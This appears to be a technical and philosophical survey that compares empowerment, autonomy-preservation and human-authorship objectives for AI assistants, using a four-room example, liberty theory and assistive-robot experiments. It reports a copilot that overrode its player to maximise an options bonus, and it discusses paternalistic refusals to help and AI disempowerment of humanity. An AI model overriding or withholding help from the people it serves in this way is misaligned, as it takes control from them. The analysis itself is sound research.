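# Should an AI keep people able to act, or make sure that they do? Empowerment, autonomy-preservation and human-authorship objectives compared

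## Being able to act and actually acting: background

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) introduced their work on assistive robots with the example of a person who wants to reach the far end of a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could get the person there by moving the objects aside or by carrying the person. If the robot clears the path, Du and colleagues wrote, the human "is still the main actor", whereas a human who is carried is passive. They thought that either kind of help could be right, depending on the context, and that the line between helping people with a hard task and doing it for them was not clearly defined.

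Anyone who designs an AI assistant has to draw that line, because the assistant needs an objective, either a quantity to maximise or a condition to meet. Much research on assistance bases the objective on what the person wants. In an assistance game, as Du and colleagues describe it, the human and the AI both try to maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. Under such an objective, the two robots in the hallway differ only in speed and effort, unless the person cares about walking.

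A different family of objectives concerns the person's own part in events. Some of these objectives protect what the person is able to do, and others look at what the person actually does. Being able to act and acting can easily occur separately. Someone standing at the end of a clear hallway is able to walk down it but may never do so. Walking through a door that locks behind you is an action that also removes your ability to go back.

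### Three objectives and two faults

An AI with an *empowerment objective* tries to increase people's ability to bring things about. The usual measure of that ability, called empowerment, comes from information theory and expresses in bits how much a person's possible actions could affect later states of the world. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed a robot that chooses its actions to maximise, or at least preserve, the empowerment of a nearby human. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars the human's path but doesn't harm the robot. The best positions for the robot are those where its body blocks the beam, but they are better than other positions only while the human is close enough to get past.

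An *autonomy-preservation objective* forbids or penalises lowering people's ability to act below some baseline, but doesn't require the AI to raise that ability. In the hallway, the robot may not add to the pile of objects but has no duty to remove any. What counts as a violation depends on the baseline. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention two possible rules: human power must not decrease over time, or it must not fall below its initial value. If a person's ability rises from 1 bit to 2 and then falls back to 1, the AI has broken the first rule but kept the second. They warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy, because sometimes everything the robot could do, including standing still, lets someone's ability fall, and they build their own system to raise power instead. Their measure of ability also differs from empowerment.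 It starts from the probability that a person would attain each of many possible goals if they pursued it, and is called *goal power* here.

A *human-authorship objective* is satisfied only if humans themselves bring about the outcome. The robot that clears the hallway seems able to satisfy this, while the robot that carries the person does not. But a passenger who chose the destination also has some claim to authorship, since the robot would not have gone there without their instruction. To settle such cases, an objective needs a measure of *causal responsibility*, the degree to which one party's conduct caused an outcome, with no praise or blame implied. The phrase "main actor" suggests this idea, though Du and colleagues did not build an objective on it. Their robot's reward has a term for the human's empowerment but none for who did the moving.

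Two faults are possible in each objective. The first is *paternalism*, which means interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good. A robot is paternalistic if it keeps the hallway blocked because the floor beyond is wet, when the person knows this and wants to go anyway.

The other fault is an AI that ends up doing everything. This results from repeated *substitution*, in which the AI brings about what the person would otherwise have brought about. One lift down one hallway hardly matters. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) discusses the concern that human control can erode through many transfers to AI, each unremarkable on its own. This can happen with everyone's consent, so an assistant can avoid paternalism and still leave people with nothing to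 do. An assistant can also be paternalistic without substitution, as when a robot bars a door for someone's safety.

The definition of substitution depends on what would "otherwise" have happened, so any test for this fault has to name the alternative it compares against. For example, a robot might carry someone who could never have moved the objects in the way alone. This is not substitution if the alternative was an idle robot, because the person would have gone nowhere, but it is if the alternative was a robot that cleared the path, because the person would then have made the trip without being carried.

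### The four-room example

The hallway has only one destination, which is too few to tell the measures apart. A slightly larger case will do.

A person stands in a hall with four doors, which lead to rooms A, B, C and D. The person wants to be in one of the rooms. An onlooker who knows nothing about the person gives each room a probability of 1/4. Boxes too heavy for the person to move block all four doors. An assistant can remove the boxes or lift the person over them.

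Walking from the hall into a room with a clear door takes three time steps, or one if the assistant carries the person. Asking, answering and objecting take no time. Any clearing of boxes happens before the clock starts, which keeps the arithmetic short. The case ends when the person enters a room, or after three time steps if they are still in the hall. The person cannot choose to stay in the hall.

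Two of the assistants rely on old records of where people wanted to go. Guesses from these records are right 90% of the time. The wrong guesses are spread evenly over the three other rooms, so each of those rooms comes up about 3.3% of the time.

| Assistant | What it does | What the person can do | Steps to reach a room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nothing | Try any of the four doors, none of which opens | Never arrives |
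| Clearing | Removes the boxes from every door | Walk into any of the four rooms | 3 |
| Asking | Asks which room the person wants and carries them there | Name any of the four rooms | 1 |
| Guessing | Guesses the room from the records and carries the person there, whatever they do | Speak or struggle, without effect | 1 |
| Switching | Guesses from the same records and carries the person there, but takes them elsewhere if they object | Object or keep quiet | 1 |

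The switching assistant announces its guess before it lifts the person. "Elsewhere" means one of the other three rooms, which the assistant picks at random, so the person cannot use an objection to say where they would rather go. The person in the example objects only when the guess is wrong. But they *could* object to a correct guess, and a measure of ability has to count that option even if nobody ever uses it.

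### State, information and cause

The measures share a small vocabulary, most of it from the mathematics of decisions made step by step.

A *state* is the model's complete description of the situation at one moment. In the four-room example, it is where the person is (the hall or one of four rooms) and which doors have boxes in front of them, which makes 5 × 2⁴ = 80 conceivable states. An *action* is what one party does at one moment, such as naming room B.

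A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Someone who chooses a door by drawing lots has a policy that gives each door a probability of 1/4. A *goal* is a condition that the person wants to hold, most simply written as the set of states in which it holds. "Be in room B" covers 16 of the 80 states, one for each arrangement of the boxes. People usually act on their goals, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, like Heitzig and Potham, give the human a separate policy for every goal, such as one for a person who wants A and another for a person who wants B. The AI can't see the person's goal, so it has one policy for all goals.

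*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and four equally likely rooms have log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Entropy is lower when the odds are uneven. Once somebody has read the records, one room has a probability of 90% and the others have 3.3% each, so the entropy drops to about 0.63 bits.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Here the records reduce the uncertainty about the wanted room from 2 bits to 0.63, so the mutual information between guess and goal is about 1.37 bits. It is symmetric (learning the goal reduces the entropy of the guess by the same amount), so it can't show which of two things influenced the other. The guess doesn't make the person want room B, and nothing the person does in the hall changes the guess, but the two agree because both result from the person's past.

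*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information between inputs and outputs that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) stress that capacity has a causal direction, unlike mutual information, because it assumes complete control over the input. Empowerment measures a person's influence as the channel capacity from their possible actions to later states of the world. A working light switch gives its user 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp, and a disconnected one gives 0. More generally, someone who can reliably produce any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026), so eight such states make 3 bits.

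The user of the light switch has that 1 bit even if they never touch it. The maximisation is over the ways a person might choose their actions, and the one that gives the maximum need not resemble anything the person would do. Du and colleagues call it a probing distribution, which is used only to compute empowerment, not to generate behaviour. *Effective empowerment* drops the maximisation and measures the influence of the person's actions given how they actually behave. It is zero for someone who never touches the switch.

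A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose boxes block doors A, C and D, door B is clear, and the person wants room B. They reach it with probability 1. If they had wanted any other room, they would have reached it with probability 0. This person is completely successful but able to reach only one of the four rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat ability counterfactually, as the probability that a human would attain a goal "were they pursuing it", and they include goals that the human may not have.

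Causation involves a different kind of counterfactual, about things that did happen. A *but-for cause* is an act or omission without which the outcome would not have occurred. Suppose an assistant cleared door B and the person then walked through it. The person would not be in room B if either act had not happened, so both are but-for causes, but the test doesn't measure which contributed more. A human-authorship objective needs a measure of how much the person contributed, which the measures of ability don't provide. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set out four quantities, ranging from how attainable a person's goals are to how much influence the person could have, and state that none of them is "the amount of control the human exerted".

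### Where the objectives came from

Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as a goal for an agent to pursue for itself. They wanted a single utility function that could underlie many specific drives, such as a bacterium's for sugar, a chimpanzee's for rank and a person's for money, and they thought that what these drives had in common was having more options. Their definition counted only effects that the agent can perceive, and *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) accordingly describes the measure as combining influence on the world with perception of that influence. Extending empowerment from the agent itself to others is central to Salge and Polani's 2017 paper, which offers the idea as a rule of thumb in the spirit of Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and expressly not as a complete account of ethical behaviour. In 2020, Du and colleagues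 reported what was, to their knowledge, the first successful use of the idea with real people, although their user study replaced channel capacity with a substitute that is easier to compute. Separately, Mitelut and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI that merely follows people's intentions will reduce their agency, partly because it can change those intentions. A peer-reviewed version followed as *Position: Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* (2024). In 2026, Heitzig and Potham objected that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they regard as a key aspect of power. Their replacement takes goals into account but, like empowerment, measures what people could do.

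## Deciding whether ability or action is what matters

Empowerment and goal power both measure what people could do. A designer who picks either one assumes that ability is what is worth protecting, and that assumption needs a defence. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether ability or action matters, mostly in debates about political freedom and about what governments owe their citizens.

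### Opportunity and exercise

Many of these debates start from Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which concerns how much a person can do without interference from others, and positive liberty, which concerns who or what controls the person's conduct. Charles Taylor took up the distinction in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985) and added two terms, which Askland explains in *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom*. On an *opportunity-concept*, freedom consists in "what it is open to us to do", whether or not we do it. On an *exercise-concept*, people are free only to the extent that they have "effectively determined" themselves and the shape of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates the contrast with doors. One can count how many are open, or ask whether the person goes through the right ones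 for the right reasons.

In the four-room example, the clearing assistant has given the person four opportunities before they take a step. On an exercise-concept, the person isn't free yet, and walking into room B may not make them free. Taylor's examples of unfree people include someone too frightened to break a norm that they have absorbed but don't really hold. If that fear sends the person into room B, they have acted and caused the outcome, but they still fail Taylor's test. His exercise-concept is therefore more demanding than a human-authorship objective, which depends on who caused the outcome, not why.

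Taylor argues that people have desires about their desires, and can recognise some of their own motives as obstacles they would gladly lose. They may have missed others, so nobody is the final authority on their own freedom. Askland objects to the outside authority that this argument invites. He also thinks the argument makes simple political freedoms impossible to define precisely, because assessing someone's right to vote would require investigating every way in which the voter might be deceiving themselves.

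This objection is serious for AI. An assistant with Taylor's exercise-concept in its objective would have to judge whether a person's motives were really their own, and could then overrule that person in the name of their freedom. Counting options avoids this problem, and so does a human-authorship objective if it depends only on the person's conduct and not on their motives.

### Why Sen and Nussbaum chose capability

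The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar distinction in his work on poverty and well-being. *Functionings* are what a person manages to do or be, such as being well fed or keeping in touch with friends. A *capability*, as he defines it in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (reposted 2020), is the opportunity to achieve valuable combinations of functionings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates the difference with two people in the same nutritional state, one fasting by choice and the other starving involuntarily.

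According to *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001), Sen has two reasons for judging societies by capability. Freedom matters in addition to the other things that make a life go well, and those other things are better when people achieve them freely. Sen contrasts this with standard consumer theory, in which removing every option except the one the consumer would have picked leaves the consumer no worse off. On that theory, someone who wants room B and finds only door B clear has lost nothing, whereas on Sen's account they have lost the freedom to enter the other three rooms.

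He also distinguishes a person's well-being from their wider *agency goals*, which can include things that do the person no good. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* explains that, for both well-being and agency goals, one can look at either what the person achieved or their freedom to achieve it.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned the approach into a list of ten central capabilities that a just society owes everyone up to a threshold. She would have the state secure these capabilities but not require particular functionings, because citizens disagree about how to live and a requirement would impose one answer on all of them. In Civil Service College's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum*, she describes a capability as a combination of "internal formation with external possibility". Free speech, for instance, depends on education as well as protective laws. By this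 standard, an assistant that keeps a person's options open while the person loses the skills to use them has preserved only the external part of the capability.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) also side with ability in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which defines control as being able to choose goals that are within reach but wouldn't come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook, and so goes hungry. They allow any overlap, from none to complete, between whoever sets the goals and the system that achieves them, so a robot cook that took the farmer's orders would seem to solve the problem.

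Critics reply that eating matters more than being able to eat. Pettit discusses Richard Arneson's version of this objection, that the freedom to go without looks like a luxury if it leaves people worse fed. Pettit thinks the better defence of capability concerns dependence. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, provides his poor subjects with food, teachers, cheap helicopter travel and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. They may decline any of it. Their prospects are excellent, but only while he feels generous, so Pettit concludes that they lack the capability.

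The asking assistant in the four-room example is a little like this ruler. Like the clearing assistant, it lets the person reach any of the four rooms, but it leaves the boxes where they are, so every trip depends on the assistant and whoever runs it. A designer who chooses ability over action still has to decide whether to count abilities that the person would lose without the assistant.

### The case for doing things oneself

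In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described the autonomous person as part author of their own life. He thought autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation, all of which are conditions for being able to choose. But he also contrasted autonomy with drifting through life without ever using one's capacity to choose, so on his view options alone don't make anyone autonomous. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that the standard should be the best set of options rather than an adequate one and, contrary to Raz, that some people may need access to immoral options. On Wall's account, an assistant that quietly removed bad options could therefore deprive some people of options they need to be autonomous.

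Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement gives a more specific reason to care about the action itself. An achievement, on her view, is the product of a difficult process, and the process must competently cause the product. A lottery winner wouldn't have become rich without buying a ticket, but getting rich this way isn't an achievement because it took no skill. It follows that nobody can be given an achievement. If an assistant gives you a solved crossword, you haven't achieved anything by receiving it.

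John Danaher and Sven Nyholm apply this to automated work. They judge an achievement by four things: the value of the result, how much the worker contributed to it other than by luck, the effort or time the worker put in, and whether the worker did it voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by software may walk as far as before, but no longer works out where to go. Danaher and Nyholm call this loss an *achievement gap*. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to them, accepts that automation threatens achievement but argues that talk of "gaps" rests on several conceptual ambiguities. It also matters whether a gap means that some achievements disappear or that people end up with fewer overall. The second claim is much harder to establish, since people may use the time saved for other achievements.

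Some losses of this kind fall outside every objective compared here. The Go champion Lee Sedol still had his skill and played his own games, but he retired in 2019, three years after losing to the program AlphaGo, because even the best human player would no longer be at the top.

### Answering for the work

*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) describes authorship as a position of "giving and asking for reasons" rather than as skilled causation. An author in this position can defend the work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and bear the consequences. Being answerable for a work is different from having caused it. A newspaper editor can answer for an unsigned article without having written any of it, while someone who presses "regenerate" forty times has had plenty of causal influence on the final picture but may have no reason for preferring it to the other thirty-nine.

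Cao thinks that whether a person is the author depends on whether they handed over the execution or the judgement. The number of steps they performed doesn't settle it, and neither does having made the final selection. Someone who can't paint but knows exactly what a picture should show, and why, can hand over the painting and still be the picture's author.

Cao still relies on causation, however, to exclude people who invent their reasons afterwards and insist that they intended a lucky result all along. The person's reasons must have made a counterfactual difference to how the work developed. A designer who adopts this view therefore still needs a causal measure, but for a person's reasons rather than their movements. That will be harder to build, and Cao offers no scale for it.

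The account does explain what is wrong with an assistant that works from old records. In Cao's example, a system may know that someone used to like blue without understanding what reason they have to use blue in this picture. The guessing assistant has the same defect, no matter how often it guesses right.

### Delegation and forced action

People don't want to do most of the things they want done. G. A. Cohen accused Sen of overlooking this and of holding an "athletic" picture of the good life, in which people flourish only through their own activity. Pettit thinks the charge would be damaging if true, and answers it by distinguishing two ways a person can decide an outcome. A person has *decisive choice* when their own act of choosing settles what happens, and *decisive preference* when what happens follows what they would have chosen, even if others do all the work. Sen's example of decisive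 preference is an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because the patient didn't want it, although they think this lowers the chance of recovery.

A person's preference is decisive only if they get the outcome *because* they prefer it, and a different preference would have produced a different outcome. The assistant that asks meets this condition, since it would have gone to room C if the person had said C, but the assistant that guesses fails it even when it guesses correctly by luck.

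Decisive preference weakens the case for requiring action, because people can delegate a great deal without losing control of their lives. Another of Sen's examples weakens it further. Natasha, a young woman, wants to go out for the evening, and the authorities order her to go out. The order violates her freedom even though she does what she would have done anyway. Sen counts this as a failure of process, which he distinguishes from the opportunities that capability describes. An AI that made people act for themselves could wrong them in the same way, even if they would all have acted without being made to.

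None of this shows that action is worthless. Natasha may well value going out, not just being able to. The example counts against an AI that forces her to go out, but not against one that leaves her free to.

### Three cases

Almost everyone who has to file a tax form wants a correct return, on time, and doesn't care about having filled it in themselves. The work may be hard, but most people wouldn't be proud of having done it, so the achievement argument hardly applies. Under a human-authorship objective that covered tax forms, people would have to fill them in for no benefit. Answerability still applies, because the taxpayer normally has to answer to the tax office for what is on the form. The assistant should therefore leave them able to explain the main entries, which is a much smaller demand than filling in the form. Pettit's worry about dependence also applies if this assistant is the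 person's only way to file.

An AI can satisfy someone who wants a novel to read by writing one, but not someone who wants to write a novel, because the writing is part of what that person wants. A measure of ability may even go up when it should go down. A text generator that follows instructions enormously increases the number of books a person could produce, and Cao warns that this kind of productive power can grow while the person's own judgement shrinks. Execution and judgement are also harder to separate in novel-writing than in most work. Dictating to a typist hands over only execution, but choosing the words is surely part of a novelist's judgement. How much of the prose the assistant may write probably depends on what the writer cares about, which can differ between writers or between chapters.

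**A person with a disability who asks to be carried** is the strongest case against requiring action. Suppose they could cross the room alone, slowly and in pain, but would rather spend the effort on something else. An assistant that refused to carry them, so that they would cross by their own effort, would be protecting an authorship they never asked for. They have chosen the destination, and being carried is their way of acting on that choice. They need the assistant to give them decisive preference, which means it takes them where they say, changes course when they change their mind, and puts them down when asked. They also need to be able to rely on it, because if they have to stay in someone's good graces to cross a room, they are in the same position as the ruler's subjects.

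### What counts as paternalism

The refusal to carry looks paternalistic, but whether it is depends on the reason for it. Gerald Dworkin's definition has three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by omitting to do it, when

1. the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
2. the first party does this without the other's consent, and
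3. the first party does it only because they believe that it will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise promote the other's interests, values or good.

The robot that keeps the hallway blocked because the floor beyond is wet meets all three conditions. If it blocks the hallway to protect someone else's freshly laid floor, it fails the third. If the person asked yesterday to be kept off wet floors, it may not meet the second, and the definition doesn't settle whether yesterday's consent outweighs today's objection. The definition also doesn't settle whether a paternalistic act is wrong, which requires a further argument.

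The first condition is the difficult one for the refusal to carry. A passing stranger who declines to carry you has not interfered with you. But if you depend on an assistant to get around, its refusals determine where you can go, which is much closer to interference.

The third condition refers to a belief, and an assistant may have no beliefs about anyone's welfare, so it is sensible to consider the designer's reason for the objective instead. A refusal is paternalistic if the designer thinks people are better off doing things for themselves, but not if the designer wants to limit how much of society AI runs, for everyone's sake. The person goes without help in both cases, so a human-authorship objective can wrong someone without being paternalistic.

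### What a designer should ask

*Is doing the task part of what the person wants?* It is for the novelist, so an objective based only on ability protects the wrong thing, because it doesn't distinguish someone who wrote their book from someone who merely could have. The taxpayer doesn't value doing the task itself, so requiring them to act would take up their time without benefiting them.

*Would the person mind who did it?* The answer can differ from the answer to the previous question. Plenty of people have no wish to sit in a parliament but would mind very much if AI systems wrote the laws. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes *incapacitation*, the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives, from *disenfranchisement*, humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could keep that capacity and still lose that influence,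 so a high score for each individual's ability would not rule out disenfranchisement. If disenfranchisement is the concern, the objective requires the author to be some group of humans, not the particular person the assistant serves. The people affected should also answer these questions themselves, because a designer who decides for them which deeds ought to matter to them becomes the kind of outside authority that Askland objected to.

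Some skills fade when people stop practising them. Where that happens, an objective that protects ability over years has a reason to leave some of the work to the person, even if the work has no value in itself. That reason is only as strong as the case for keeping the skill, which is weak for filling in tax forms unless the assistant is the only alternative to doing them oneself. Offering someone practice is also different from withholding help until they practise. If the assistant withholds help from someone who depends on it, without their consent and only for their own good, it meets Dworkin's conditions for paternalism.

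## Measuring ability by channel capacity

A designer who decides to protect people's ability to act needs a numerical measure of it. One such measure is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states.

### The formula

The empowerment of a person in state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where the mutual information is a difference between two entropies:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

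A is a sequence of actions that the person might take, and S′ is the state after the last of them. The length of the sequence is called the *horizon*. H(S′ | s) is the uncertainty about S′ for an onlooker who knows only the starting state, and it is high when different actions lead to different states. H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty left once the onlooker also knows the actions, which is high when the outcome depends largely on chance. The difference between the two is the amount of variation in the later state that the person's actions account for.

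Both entropies depend on the probability of each later state given each sequence of actions, and these probabilities are the channel. An assistant's policy is part of the channel, so replacing the assistant can change a person's empowerment even if the person stays the same. The probabilities must describe what would happen if somebody set the actions from outside. As Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment*, data from ordinary behaviour give the right channel only if nothing influences both the actions and the outcomes, and the outcomes don't influence the actions.

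That leaves p(a), the probability of each sequence of actions. "Max" means taking the highest result over every possible p(a). The p(a) that gives this result is used only to calculate the score, so the score carries no information about what the person actually does.

When every sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, H(S′ | A, s) is zero and the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of reachable states.

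### The five assistants

In the four-room example, the horizon is three time steps and S′ is where the person ends up, either the hall or one of the rooms. Objections count as actions.

| Assistant | What the person's actions change | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nothing, since every action leaves them in the hall | 0 bits |
| Clearing | Which of four rooms they enter | 2 bits |
| Asking | Which of four rooms they enter | 2 bits |
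| Guessing | Nothing, since every action leads to the guessed room | 0 bits |
| Switching | Whether they enter the announced room or a random other one | 1 bit |

With the switching assistant, an objection leads to one of the three unannounced rooms at random, so counting all four reachable rooms would give too high a score, 2 bits. The best probe is to object half the time. The announced room then has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each, which makes H(S′ | s) about 1.79 bits. Knowing whether the person objected still leaves about 0.79 bits of uncertainty on average. Subtracting this gives a score of 1 bit, the maximum with only two actions, "object" and "keep quiet".

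Empowerment gives the clearing assistant and the asking assistant the same score, although the person walks with the first and is a passenger with the second. It also doesn't account for Pettit's worry about dependence, because the asking assistant scores 2 bits for as long as it keeps obeying. The idle and guessing assistants get the same score as each other too, although the idle one leaves the person stranded and the guessing one takes them where they want to go nine times out of ten.

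Suppose the asking assistant mishears one request in ten and takes the person to one of the other three rooms at random. It now takes people to the right room 90% of the time, the same as the guessing assistant. Its score falls from 2 bits to about 1.37, while the guessing assistant's score is still 0. The scores differ because only the asking assistant lets the person's request influence where they go.

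### Horizon and sensors

These scores depend on the three-step horizon. Walking to a room takes three steps, so if the horizon is one step, the person with the clearing assistant can't reach a room and their empowerment is 0. The asking assistant needs only one step, so the person it helps still has 2 bits. A designer who picks a short horizon therefore favours carrying people over clearing their way, perhaps without noticing.

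The earliest demonstration of empowerment used a maze of 10 by 10 squares, in which an agent could move in four directions or stay put. For a horizon of five steps, *Empowerment* gives scores from 3.46 bits in the worst squares to 5.52 in the best, or from about 11 reachable squares to about 46. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny cell can score the same as one in an open field if the walls are a step away. With a very long horizon, the agent can reach every square from any other, so all squares score the same.

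The designer must also decide which differences between states count. In another of these early grids, an agent could push a box around. Squares near the box scored higher than other squares only when the agent could perceive where the box was, although the box moved just as easily either way.

Including too much in S′ is as bad as including too little. If S′ in the four-room example included a sound recording of the hall, each different shout would produce a different state, and the guessing assistant's passenger would gain bits just by shouting. Even with a sensible choice of S′, options that nobody wants count in full, which is the main reason for measures based on goals.

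### Estimating the score

The standard method for small worlds with some randomness in them is the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*, which finds the best probe by repeated correction. It works as follows:

1. Give every action (or sequence of actions) the same probability.
2. For each action, compute how far its outcomes differ from the average outcomes under the current probe. Call this difference d, measured in bits.
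3. Multiply each action's probability by 2ᵈ, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Average d over the new probe to get an estimate of empowerment, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the clearing assistant has cleared every door and room D turns out to have a second door. The person now has five actions, each with a probability of 1/5, and they end up in D 2/5 of the time. Entering A, B or C has a d of log₂ 5, or about 2.32, while each way into D has a d of log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32. The average is 1.92 bits. The correction multiplies the probability of entering A, B or C by 5 and the probability of using each door into D by 2.5. After rescaling, A, B and C each have a probability of 1/4 and each door into D has 1/8. This makes all four rooms equally likely and raises the score to 2 bits. Further corrections don't change it, because the extra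 door doesn't give the person any more influence over where they end up.

The difficulty is the number of sequences. Five possible moves per step give 3,125 sequences over five steps and almost ten million over ten. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, considered that the algorithm needed too much computation to run on a working robot. They assumed that outcomes follow bell curves, for which the difference d has an exact formula, and tested this on a simulated pendulum. The pendulum scored highest when upright, where a small push can send it either way.

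Du and colleagues used two cruder methods. In a small grid, they sampled 1,000 trajectories, counted the distinct final states and took the logarithm. This works if the world is deterministic and the sample finds every reachable state. For continuous movement, where almost every final state is distinct, they replaced the count with the variance of the final states, which measures how spread out they are.

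Variance is quick to compute, but it differs from empowerment. Someone who can reach only the points 0 and 10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment, while someone who can reach 1, 2, 3 and 4 has 2 bits. If the reachable points are equally likely, however, the variance is 25 for the first person and 1.25 for the second. Variance also rises when wind blows a person about, even though the wind reduces their control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes noise is low and the same in every state.

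### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped the maximisation. Their reason was partly practical, since an assistant can collect examples of how people behave but not of how they would behave under the best possible probe. Effective empowerment, as they define it, is the expected sum over time of

γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

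where aₜ is what the person does at time t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, with near states likelier than distant ones. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later influence count for less. Both the person and the assistant follow their actual policies.

In the switching assistant example, the person objects only when the assistant guesses wrong, which happens 10% of the time, so a single journey gives them about 0.47 bits of effective empowerment against a capacity of 1 bit. (The discount doesn't matter here because a single journey has only one term in the sum.) If better records made the guesses 99% accurate, the assistant would settle almost everything and the person would seldom intervene. Effective empowerment would fall to about 0.08 bits, but capacity would stay at 1 bit because the person could still object as easily as before.

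Effective empowerment still does not measure who did what. With the clearing assistant, a person equally likely to want any of the four rooms has 2 bits of effective empowerment. A person who always wants room B has none, because their action never varies, even though they walk there themselves every time. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment could in principle gain by making people less predictable, which would hardly help them.

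To estimate the measure, Myers and colleagues train two neural networks to pick out the state that really came later from a batch of alternatives. One network receives the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action. The other receives the same input without the person's action. If the extra input makes the true later state easier to find, then the person's action carried information about the future. The difference between the networks' scores estimates the logarithm of

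P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s),

up to a constant that doesn't affect which assistant does best. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information. The assistant then learns by trial and error, with the difference in scores as its reward.

This procedure learns from observed behaviour, so it can mistake a correlation produced by a common cause for influence. Suppose the guessing assistant's passenger always calls out the room they want. The call changes nothing, but it matches the destination 90% of the time, because the call and the guess both reflect what the person has wanted all along. If the state given to the networks leaves out the old records and the guess, the procedure will estimate about 1.37 bits of influence for someone who has none. Adding the guess to the state brings the estimate back to zero. The designer therefore has to include in the state everything the assistant knows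 about the person.

Myers and colleagues also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward, where reward represents what the person wants. The square root of effective empowerment is at most (β/e) × J, where J is the average reward the person obtains, β is how closely their choices follow reward, and e ≈ 2.718. The proof assumes that all ways of spreading reward over the states are equally likely, that any state can eventually be reached, and that γ is close to 1.

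The assumption that any state can always be reached rules out irreversible steps, including those in the four-room example, which ends when the person enters a room. The guarantee also doesn't hold in reverse, since the guessing assistant's passengers do well with no effective empowerment.

### Assistants trained to empower

Du and colleagues' experiments of 2020 started with a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person was going. One version increased the person's empowerment. Another used *goal inference*, which means that it kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated these as the person moved. A trial failed if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps. These are the results over 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre of the grid:

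| Assistant | Success | Mean steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, by counting states | 100% | 4.8 |
| Empowerment, by variance | 100% | 6.71 |

Empowerment was a safer choice than goal inference when the list of goals was long or wrong, but it was always slower. The step counts make goal inference look somewhat faster than it was, because they leave out failed trials. When the person was trapped in a corner with only two blocks in the way, goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time even with a bad list.

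The goal-inference assistant failed because it would put a block on top of the true goal, and the simulated person would then wait beside it forever, giving the assistant no further clue. A real person would probably complain, and an assistant that could ask a question would not need to guess. The comparison therefore favours empowerment over a weak form of goal inference.

Du and colleagues then tested the variance method on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot shared the controls without being given the site's location. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only to land successfully and 50 with one whose reward also included a small bonus for variance, in an order that varied between players. Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the first copilot and 33% with the second, a difference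 very unlikely to be due to chance.

Players also rated how much control they had, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.6 with the ordinary copilot and 4.7 with the empowerment copilot, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. Some players said that the craft was steadier and that they had less control over moving it left or right. Player and copilot steered the same craft, and the variance was measured from random flights of that craft, so it reflected how controllable the craft was but could not separate the player's influence from the copilot's.

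When Du and colleagues raised the bonus too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground. Myers and colleagues describe the same risk with a family that wants a child. Having a child leaves fewer options for holidays, so an assistant that maximised the family's options would work against their wishes.

Their own experiments compared an assistant trained on effective empowerment with one trained using Du and colleagues' method. On the original grid with two blocks, both did about equally well in the end, but the effective empowerment assistant took longer to learn. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than the other assistant, which did worse than one that moved at random.

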